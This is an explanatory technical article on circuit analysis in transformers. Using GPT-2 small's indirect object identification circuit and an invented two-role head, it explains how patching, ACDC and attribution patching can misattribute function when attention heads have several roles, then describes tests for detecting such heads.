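# How attention heads with several roles affect circuit analysis

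## Attention heads as the units of circuit analysis

Circuit analysis explains how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, and most of it deals with transformers, the networks behind modern language models. An analyst picks a narrow behaviour, searches the model for the few components that produce it, and works out what each contributes. These components are usually attention heads, units of a transformer layer that each read from some earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) and write a vector computed from them. Many heads do several unrelated things, but the standard methods give each head one score and one label.

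### What a head computes

A transformer keeps one vector, $x_i$, for each token position $i$. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this field's work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144. "Head 10.2" means layer 10, head 2, counting both from zero.

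A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

In GPT-2 small $x_i$ has 768 dimensions and each of these vectors has $d_{\text{head}} = 64$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ sets how much attention $i$ pays to $j$. The softmax function turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one:

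$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad j \le i$$

The head then averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i$$

Finally the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream:

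$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} h(x)_i$$

(These formulas leave out bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling of $x_i$ before each layer reads it.)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described two properties of attention heads that circuit analysis depends on. First, a head's computation splits into two nearly separate parts. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ determines where the head attends, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes once it attends there. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. Second, heads in a layer are independent and additive. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking its heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, which is equivalent to running each head alone and summing the outputs. An experimenter can therefore remove or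 replace one head's contribution without changing the rest of the layer.

Heads in different layers interact when an earlier head's output enters a later head's queries, keys or values. Output that enters through the queries or keys changes where the later head attends, and output that enters through the values changes what information it moves.

### The running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the subject's first and second occurrences, S1+1 is the token right after S1, and END is the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. The prompts came from 15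 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the two names.

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small is good at the task. Across 100,000 prompts, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, though this figure compares only the two names. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had models generate the answer outright, and GPT-2 small got 92% on their version of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on another set of prompts. The use of IOI in two such recent works suggests that it remains a central example, even though the model is now very old and very small.

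The usual measure of performance is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. Here, the difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 on IOI, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this metric for two reasons. First, it cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that predicts a name without favoring either one. Second, logits are close to linear in the residual stream, so a head that adds a certain vector changes the difference by a roughly fixed amount, whereas its effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting point. However, a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so they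 advise checking the two logits separately.

### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. Its nodes are components, and its edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Because the residual stream is a sum, an edge can run directly from a head in layer 2 to a head in layer 9. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the model into nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow distilled from earlier studies, in which researchers pick a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then define the graph, and only then test which parts of it matter. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates this last step.

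The main test is activation patching. It needs a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which matches it except for some chosen piece of information. For IOI, Wang and colleagues corrupted the sentence by putting in three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no indirect object to find. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and writes it over the same activation in a run on the other prompt. There are two directions:

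- **Noising** puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If performance drops, the original activation was necessary.
- **Denoising** puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If performance comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising can identify different heads. Some transformer components work only when two earlier heads both provide their signals. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising just one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Other components need a signal from only one of the two heads. In that case denoising finds both, while noising them one at a time finds neither because the untouched head still provides the signal.

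The choice of corruption matters as much as the direction. Heimersheim and Nanda give several examples for IOI. Swapping in a different name traces where the model stores the name itself. Making Mary the giver instead of John traces which name is the indirect object. Replacing the repeated John with a new name traces the detection of repeats. Patching picks up only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and its results don't cover behaviour on other kinds of prompt. A head can therefore do many things that a given pair of prompts doesn't reveal.

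Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which is somewhat arbitrary because later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only the information that varies across the set. For example, if a head always outputs some name, the average preserves the information that it is a name, but not which one. Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, so it is the same as noising.

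Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so on its own it cannot distinguish a direct influence from one that passes through other heads. Path patching can. In Wang and colleagues' version, the procedure for a sending head and a chosen receiver goes as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted run. Hold every other head at its clean value, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver now gets as input.
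3. Run the clean prompt a last time with the receiver's input set to that recorded value, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

The receiver can be the final logits, or only the query, key or value input of a later head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through the model. Researchers can use a set of paths to make claims they can't make with a list of nodes, such as that two heads both matter but the connection between them doesn't.

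Once an analyst has a candidate circuit, the standard check is faithfulness: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 that it recovers nothing. Wang and colleagues used a plainer comparison without the baseline. Their circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87%.

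The 87% faithfulness score depends on how it was measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-scored the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes, with a median well over 100% in the variant closest to the original hypothesis. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method.

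### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Position where it works | Mainly attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Copies information about the subject one token along |
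| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Gives the same signal, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Alters the name movers' queries so that they attend less to the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Copies the indirect object to the output |
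| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, which resemble name movers; also 9.7, 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Varies between IO, S1 and S2 | Mostly takes over when the name movers are gone |

The evidence for the name movers is good. They put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other labels are looser. The researchers called heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their classes because their attention spreads over other tokens too. The backup class consists of the eight heads outside every other class whose effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed. Four of them resemble name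 movers. Of the other four, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers that name's score.

The backup heads matter a lot for method because they compensate when other heads are removed. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The circuit is also incomplete. A search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left the two as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly the size of the whole effect.

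Strictly, the nodes in this circuit are pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit contains 1.1% of all such pairs in the model. For example, it includes head 5.5 only at S2 and doesn't describe what that head does at other positions.

### Why heads became the usual node

Wang and colleagues focused on heads because only heads move information between positions, and IOI mostly involves moving names. Heads are also practical units to study because the architecture already defines them, their outputs add up cleanly, and their attention patterns are easy to inspect. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, compared with roughly 37,000 MLP neurons, so testing every head takes little compute. Six of the seven earlier circuit studies that Miller and colleagues tabulated used heads as nodes, often together with whole MLPs.

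Nodes can also be finer-grained than whole heads. *APP* (2025), on speeding up path patching, lists separate query, key and value activations among the possible nodes, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from single neurons. But whole heads remain a common default, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark describes nodes as typically submodules or heads.

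None of these reasons implies that a head does only one thing. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, presents a tool for browsing what heads do across ordinary text. It treats heads as a stand-in for the true units of attention, which nobody has yet identified.

### Heads with more than one role

A role is one behavior of a head, defined by where it attends in some class of contexts and what it writes there. A polysemantic head has two or more unrelated roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. One of them is head 10.2, the backup name mover from the table. It also copies digits from earlier in a text and helps to complete web addresses.

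Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear example of a head with several roles in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified that the head measures the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. It also attends from the second piece of a split long word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

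The definition specifies "unrelated" roles because a head can contribute to different tasks by doing the same thing in each. The same researchers examined a head known for picking out the right option in multiple-choice questions and found that it was also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. In all these settings it seemed to copy whatever the context had marked as relevant, so their tentative best guess is that it has a single broad role.

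Polysemanticity is familiar from neurons, where it goes together with superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so features share units and overlap. The two are necessarily linked in neurons because a neuron's output is a single number $a$ times a fixed vector $w$. If a neuron fires both for years and for newlines, it writes along $w$ in either case, and its output alone doesn't show a later component which one occurred. Distinguishing them requires other neurons, and representing features across shared neurons in this way is already superposition.

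A head is different because its output $h(x)_i$ can vary in more than one direction, over as many as 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. Suppose two roles write along non-parallel directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. Then some reading vector $p$ satisfies $p \cdot u_1 = 1$ and $p \cdot u_2 = 0$. A later component with $p$ among its input weights reads the first role but not the second, without using any other head's output. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

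An attention head can also be polysemantic with superposition, if its roles overlap in direction or if a role is spread over several heads. The researchers have not determined which description fits their line-width head. They suspect that some roles spread across heads, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

If a head writes the outputs of its different roles in separate directions, later components can read one without reading another. But patching the whole head overwrites the entire vector $h(x)_i$, including the output of every role the head is performing at that position.

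## How scoring whole heads misattributes function, by hand and in ACDC

When an analyst patches a whole head and records the change in logit difference, that one number combines the effects of everything the head does on the prompt. A sweep over GPT-2 small gives 144 such numbers, one per head. The analyst keeps the heads with large numbers, looks at where they attend, and names them. Someone working by hand might notice that a head is behaving oddly, but ACDC, the search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, uses only the numbers.

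### How ACDC works

ACDC starts from the model's full graph and deletes every connection it can delete without changing the output much. The user supplies the graph $G$, clean prompts $x_i$ with corrupted partners $x'_i$, and a threshold $\tau > 0$. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and save all activations. Let the candidate circuit $H$ start as a copy of $G$.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input and begin at the output.
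3. At node $v$, pick a node $w$ that feeds into it and cut the edge $w \to v$ on trial. Node $v$ now receives $w$'s output from the corrupted run, while $w$'s other edges stay as they were.
4. Make the cut permanent if it moves the candidate's predictions away from the full model's by less than the threshold, and otherwise restore the edge:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

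5. Test the remaining edges into $v$, then move to the next node, until the walk reaches the input.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token $t$ are from the model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_t p_G(t) \log \frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

ACDC averages this divergence over the prompts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so a circuit can't score well by outperforming the full model. Circuits can score well that way on the logit difference. When Conmy and colleagues had the search maximise it on IOI, some circuits exceeded 15, while the full model reached only 4.11 on their prompts.

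Each trial compares the new candidate circuit with the current one, so earlier cuts affect later ones. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing the first doesn't affect the behaviour because the second still works, but then the second has to stay. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer like this, and ACDC kept just one of the two heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in larger models. They extracted 75 ACDC circuits for a copying task from five open language models in the Pythia family. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave different edges, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. An ACDC circuit is therefore best read as one of several possible circuits for the behaviour.

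### What ACDC recovers

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with two digits above 17. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC found about a quarter of it. This run's metric was the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, instead of the standard KL divergence.

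On IOI, an ACDC run with KL divergence and $\tau = 0.0575$ found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The run used 50 prompts from a single template.

To compare settings, Conmy and colleagues swept the threshold and counted how many hand-found edges ACDC recovered and how many other edges it included. They summarised each sweep as an area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

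| Task | KL, corrupted prompts | KL, zeros | Task metric, corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The columns differ in the metric and in what the cut edges carry. For two of the three tasks, these choices determine whether ACDC does well or no better than chance. The results vary even more on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC scored 0.68 and 0.20 on them when the cut edges carried activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when the edges carried zeros.

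ACDC also tends to miss negative heads, which work against the right answer. With the logit difference as the metric, it did not find the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 at any threshold, because cutting a negative head raises the logit difference and so always looks harmless. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, but even then the two heads appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered $\tau$ to about 0.004. The circuit then had 443 edges and included heads outside the hand-made circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Heimersheim and Nanda call negative components an unsolved problem, because a circuit with half the positive heads and none of the negative ones can seem to recover the full behaviour.

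### Which graphs Conmy and colleagues used

ACDC doesn't require whole heads as nodes, because the user chooses the graph. The options Conmy and colleagues list include separate query, key and value activations, individual neurons, and a separate node for each token position.

The ACDC runs differed in how finely they divided the model. The nine-head IOI circuit came from a graph of whole heads, which let the search finish in eight minutes on one GPU. The AUC comparisons on IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings used separate query, key and value inputs for each head. The figure of 32,000 edges comes from this split, since GPT-2 small has only about 11,600 if each head has a single input. None of these three graphs separated token positions. A run on gendered pronouns did separate them, with nodes for five chosen tokens and the remaining positions grouped together.

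Leaving out positions hid a known result in the docstring task. Earlier researchers had found by hand that head 1.4 of that small model performs two functions at different positions. Conmy and colleagues point out that nobody could infer this from ACDC's output at any level of detail they tried. They left positions out to save computing time and say that the method allows them.

The finer graph gives each head separate query, key and value inputs, but the head still writes a single output vector, and each edge leaving the head carries the whole vector.

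### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs at least one forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these trials with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

$$g(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v m$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $m$ is the metric, and $\nabla_v m$ is its gradient with respect to $v$'s input on the clean prompt. The dot product is a linear estimate of how much the metric would change if $v$ received $u$'s corrupted output instead of its clean one. All edges into $v$ share the same gradient because $v$'s input is a sum of upstream outputs, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model. EAP then averages the absolute scores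 over prompt pairs and keeps the top $k$ edges.

EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated them about twofold. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. EAP can't use KL divergence because its gradient is zero on the clean prompt, where the divergence is at its minimum.

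Later work has improved the estimates. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, showed that the straight-line assumption fails for saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, though a large change could redirect its attention. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly for queries and keys. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction for components that look unreliable. Correcting 7% to 19% of components in three models reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

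Better estimates help with speed and missed edges. But these methods still estimate the effect of replacing a component's whole output, and even the exact value can mislead when a head has two roles.

### An invented head with two roles

Take an invented model and its head 7.5, and the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the final word the head divides its attention equally between two roles:

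- **The name role** finds the name that occurs only once and raises its logit. Here that adds 2.0 to Mary.
- **The opener role** finds the first word of the current clause and makes it more likely to come again. In ordinary text that word could be anything. Here it happens to be "John", which gains 1.8.

Both roles contribute directly to the final logits. The model assigns a probability of 70% to Mary, 2% to John, and 28% to all other words combined, so the logit difference between Mary and John is about 3.56.

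### Opposite effects cancel

The analyst corrupts the prompt with three new names, as Wang and colleagues did, and patches the head. The logit for Mary falls by 2.0 and the logit for John by 1.8, so the logit difference falls by only 0.2. An analyst who ignores heads that change the difference by less than 0.5 drops this one, even though it is among the most active heads on the prompt.

EAP makes the same mistake. Write the change in the head's output as $\Delta a + \Delta b$, one term for each role. Then

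$$g = (\Delta a + \Delta b)^\top \nabla_v m = -2.0 + 1.8 = -0.2$$

The absolute value comes after this sum, so it can't undo the cancellation. Taking absolute values does help in other cases. Kramár and colleagues take them separately for each pair of prompts, which keeps a head that helps on one prompt and hurts on another from averaging to zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores each unit by summing the absolute scores of its edges, so roles that act through different edges don't cancel. Neither method helps when both roles use the same edge on the same prompt. Roles at different positions can also cancel, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this distorts EAP's rankings.

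KL divergence does better here. Patching the head lowers both names relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and Mary's probability drops from 70% to 25%. The divergence is 0.46, eight times the threshold in ACDC's nine-head IOI run, so ACDC would keep the edge. But suppose the opener role had instead lowered Mary's logit by 1.8. Patching would then change that logit by only 0.2 and leave the other words' logits unchanged. The divergence would be 0.004, and ACDC would cut the edge.

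An edge whose score changes sign between prompts may have mixed roles. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) found that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI scored positive in some of ten samples and negative in others, as did 6.5% of Qwen-2.5's edges on multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests noisy scoring as a cause, but an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others would produce the same pattern, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

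### Two unrelated connections look like one path

With KL divergence, head 7.5 stays in the graph, but another error becomes possible. To illustrate it, we can add two heads connected to 7.5. The earlier head, 3.7, detects the repeated name and passes this information to 7.5's query. Without it, 7.5's name role would split its attention evenly between Mary and the first John. The later head, 10.4, reads only the opener role's output and uses it to shift attention away from John, which adds 1.0 to Mary's logit.

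| Intervention | Change in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 3.7 → 7.5 | −2.0 | 0.16 |
| Cut 7.5 → 10.4 | −1.0 | 0.12 |
| Corrupt only the path 3.7 → 7.5 → 10.4 | 0 | 0 |

ACDC correctly keeps both edges, from 3.7 to 7.5 and from 7.5 to 10.4, because each one matters. But 10.4 gets no information about the repeated name from 3.7, because the signal from 3.7 affects only the name role of 7.5, and 10.4 doesn't read that role's output. The graph still shows a path from 3.7 through 7.5 to 10.4, which a reader will naturally take to mean that this information reaches 10.4.

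Separating the query, key and value inputs doesn't fix this. We would see that 3.7 feeds the query, but the edge to 10.4 would still start from the whole head. The last row of the table requires path patching that sends the change in 7.5's output only to 10.4. ACDC tests edges one at a time and never runs that experiment.

### A role that both prompts share disappears

Suppose instead that the corrupted prompt changes only Mary's name, to "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The opener role finds "John" in both prompts and writes the same vector, so patching changes only the name role's output. The head's score rises from 0.2 to 2.0, and the head looks like a pure name copier.

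A different corruption makes 7.5 look like a negative head instead. In "When Mary and John went to the store, then John gave a drink to", the name role still finds Mary, but the clause now opens with "then". Patching the head at the final position removes the 1.8 from John's logit, so the logit difference goes up. All three experiments use the same model and clean prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider this selectivity an advantage of patching, but they recommend trying several corruptions if necessary, to avoid missing what any one of them leaves unchanged.

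Conmy and colleagues ran into the problem with their compiled transformers. Some components in these models depend only on a token's position, which is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. ACDC recovered none of these components until the researchers randomised the position information in the corrupted runs.

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) measured heads' contributions to predictions in GPT-2 small without patching, by comparing each vector a head writes with the sum it is added to. Heads that attend to the previous token contributed both on IOI prompts and on prompts with three different names, so they disappeared when the researchers subtracted one set of results from the other. Patching can still find such a head if its output differs between the prompts, and Wang and colleagues found two previous token heads this way.

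Ferrando and Voita examined the usual corrupted prompts for the Greater-Than task, in which the starting year is changed to end in "01". The same heads stayed important, because a model given "1701" must still avoid answering "00" and so still has to compare numbers. When the year ended in "00" instead, the heads associated with the comparison became less important. A one-digit change in the corrupted prompt therefore determines whether the contrast isolates number comparison.

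### A label from one task becomes the head's function

The analyst who replaced only Mary has good evidence for calling head 7.5 a "name mover". The head attends to the right name, raises that name's logit, and scores 2.0. The label accurately describes what those experiments measured.

Suppose someone then runs the model on ordinary text and collects 1,000 positions where the head clearly has an effect. At 30 of them it copies a name that occurs once, at 600 it repeats a clause opener, and at the other 370 its behavior is unexamined. The label fits every test prompt but only 3% of these positions. Testing more IOI prompts would make the analyst more confident in the label without revealing any of what the head does at the other 97%.

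Patching results apply only to the prompts used. Readers of a circuit diagram can easily forget this, because the diagram labels the heads but the prompts appear in the methods section.

Comparing circuits by their heads can mislead in the same way, because two tasks that share many heads don't necessarily share a mechanism. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested how well circuits transfer by running each task's circuit on other tasks. One task was to name a capital city's country, and another was to name a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits shared 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories, partly because the category circuit is much larger. Still, the overlap in nodes didn't show how well either circuit would transfer.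 Heads with several roles could contribute to such results, but the experiment didn't test for them.

### Why benchmarks don't catch these errors

Atkinson and Prakash (2024) report relatively poor results for ACDC in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, and Atkinson credits its fame mainly to how it framed the problem. That framing included grading algorithms against circuits that people had already found. Conmy and colleagues themselves say that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. A further problem is that the human and the algorithm can make the same mistakes when both work with whole heads.

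A human analyst measured 0.2 for head 7.5 and left it out of the reference circuit. This grading would count an algorithm as correct if it dropped the head for the same reason, but would record a false positive if the algorithm detected the head's two roles and kept it. If the human and the algorithm use the same corrupted prompts, a role the head plays on both the original and corrupted prompts will be missing from both circuits. Labels don't affect the score, because the AUC depends only on which edges are in the circuit.

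The reference circuit used to score circuit-finding algorithms can itself contain false paths. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit mostly as connections between classes of heads. To turn this into a graph, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the other for each pair of connected classes. They also included all connections between these heads and the MLPs, the inputs and the outputs, for a total of 1,041 edges. If one of the head-to-head edges joins two unrelated roles, an algorithm that includes it is still credited with a correct edge.

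Hanna and colleagues argue for testing faithfulness instead, and their results show why. EAP's circuits overlap heavily with hand-made ones, but on IOI their faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching passed 0.8. Faithfulness is the better test of whether a circuit works, but it too would miss the errors with head 7.5:

- Leaving the head out costs 0.2 of a logit difference of 3.56, so faithfulness stays at 0.94.
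- The false path costs nothing, because both of its edges belong in the circuit.
- A role that does the same thing in both prompts keeps working even outside the circuit, because its corrupted output equals its clean output.
- The measurement runs on the prompts that produced the label, so it can't show what the head does elsewhere.

Many studies evaluate circuits coarsely, keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the algorithm rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

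One remedy is to build models whose circuits the experimenter already knows. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. In tests on 16 of them, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep, and plain EAP did poorly. These models avoid the errors of hand-made answer keys, but they contain no heads like 7.5. In most of them, training assigns each attention head of the known circuit to one head of the new model and penalises any effect the other components have on the answer. Each model performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues note that this leaves too few features for superposition. An algorithm could therefore score perfectly on this benchmark and still misjudge a head with two roles. Testing for that error would require a model trained so that one head has two known roles, and an answer key that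 lists them separately.

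## Testing whether a head has more than one role

The roles of heads in ordinary language models aren't known in advance, so an analyst has to infer them from what each head does. Task prompts mostly show the role already known, so the tests below start from ordinary text. The easiest tests record where the head attends. Later ones examine what it writes and how its internal vectors group.

### Sorting attention patterns

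A head's attention weights $A_{ij}$ at one position $i$ form a row. The analyst collects rows from many passages and sorts them by which tokens get the attention.

In 2023 researchers tested head 1.4 of the docstring model, a four-layer transformer without MLPs, after it had shown two behaviours in the docstring circuit. They used 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data, which gave about 5 million rows of attention. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. Most often the head attended to the last few tokens. The next most common were inactive rows, where it attended to the markers for the beginning and end of a text, and rows that fit no category. At line breaks followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fit no category. The researchers believe that in most of these the head attends from an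 indented line break to a more deeply indented one, a behaviour missing from their list.

Sorting shows where a head attends, but the model may not depend on that attention. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where the behaviour occurs, they replaced the head's attention row with one that attends only to the first token, then checked whether the model still predicted the obvious next token.

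| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction | Mean probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction: attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Indentation: attends to a more deeply indented line break | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous token: attends mostly to the token just before | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions had little effect. On the induction prompts, for instance, it lowered the correct token's probability by less than 5 percentage points. The damage therefore comes from losing a specific behaviour at a specific position. But the researchers built these prompts to bring the behaviours out, so the table doesn't show how much each one matters in ordinary text. They also didn't work out how the head implements the behaviours, so some of them may share a mechanism.

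The number of roles that sorting finds depends heavily on the threshold. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, used a much looser one than 95% on BERT, a language model from 2018. For a role that should attend to a set of tokens $S$ in an input of $n$ tokens, they computed

$$\beta = \frac{n}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}$$

which is the average attention to tokens in $S$ relative to the average over all tokens. A head got the role if a statistical test on 1,000 inputs showed that its mean score exceeded 3. In a 100-token input, a head would reach that score for a five-token neighbourhood with only 15% of its attention. One head in layer 7 qualified for eight of the nine roles on one task. Some of these roles also pick out the same attention. On average 71% of the heads that followed grammatical relations also counted as local heads, because a word's subject or object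 is usually close by.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, used 100 passages from novels to measure how all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B divided their attention among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to content words at least 65 tokens back. Oskin first excluded attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one in a text, that heads attend to when they have nothing to retrieve. Sinks took 60% of all attention, so a count that included them would mostly describe attention that retrieves nothing. Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave 23% of its remaining attention to its most common operation. But when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure.

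The census doesn't show that the 1,005 heads are polysemantic, because most of its twelve operations are defined by distance. A head that always finds the subject of a verb would be spread over several operations, while a head with two unrelated roles could fall under just one if both roles involved the previous token. For the question of roles, the census is most useful as a warning that how many roles a head seems to have depends on the categories used.

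### Sorting only the positions where the head matters

Attention patterns become more informative when the analyst keeps only the positions where the head affects the prediction. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) did this for head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The researchers found them from the weights alone, by passing a token through the model's first MLP, the head's $W_O W_V$ and the final map to logits, then checking whether the token's successor scored above every other member of its sequence. A head qualified if it succeeded on more than half the tokens from eight sequences, including numbers, days and letters. Head 12.0 had the highest score in the model.

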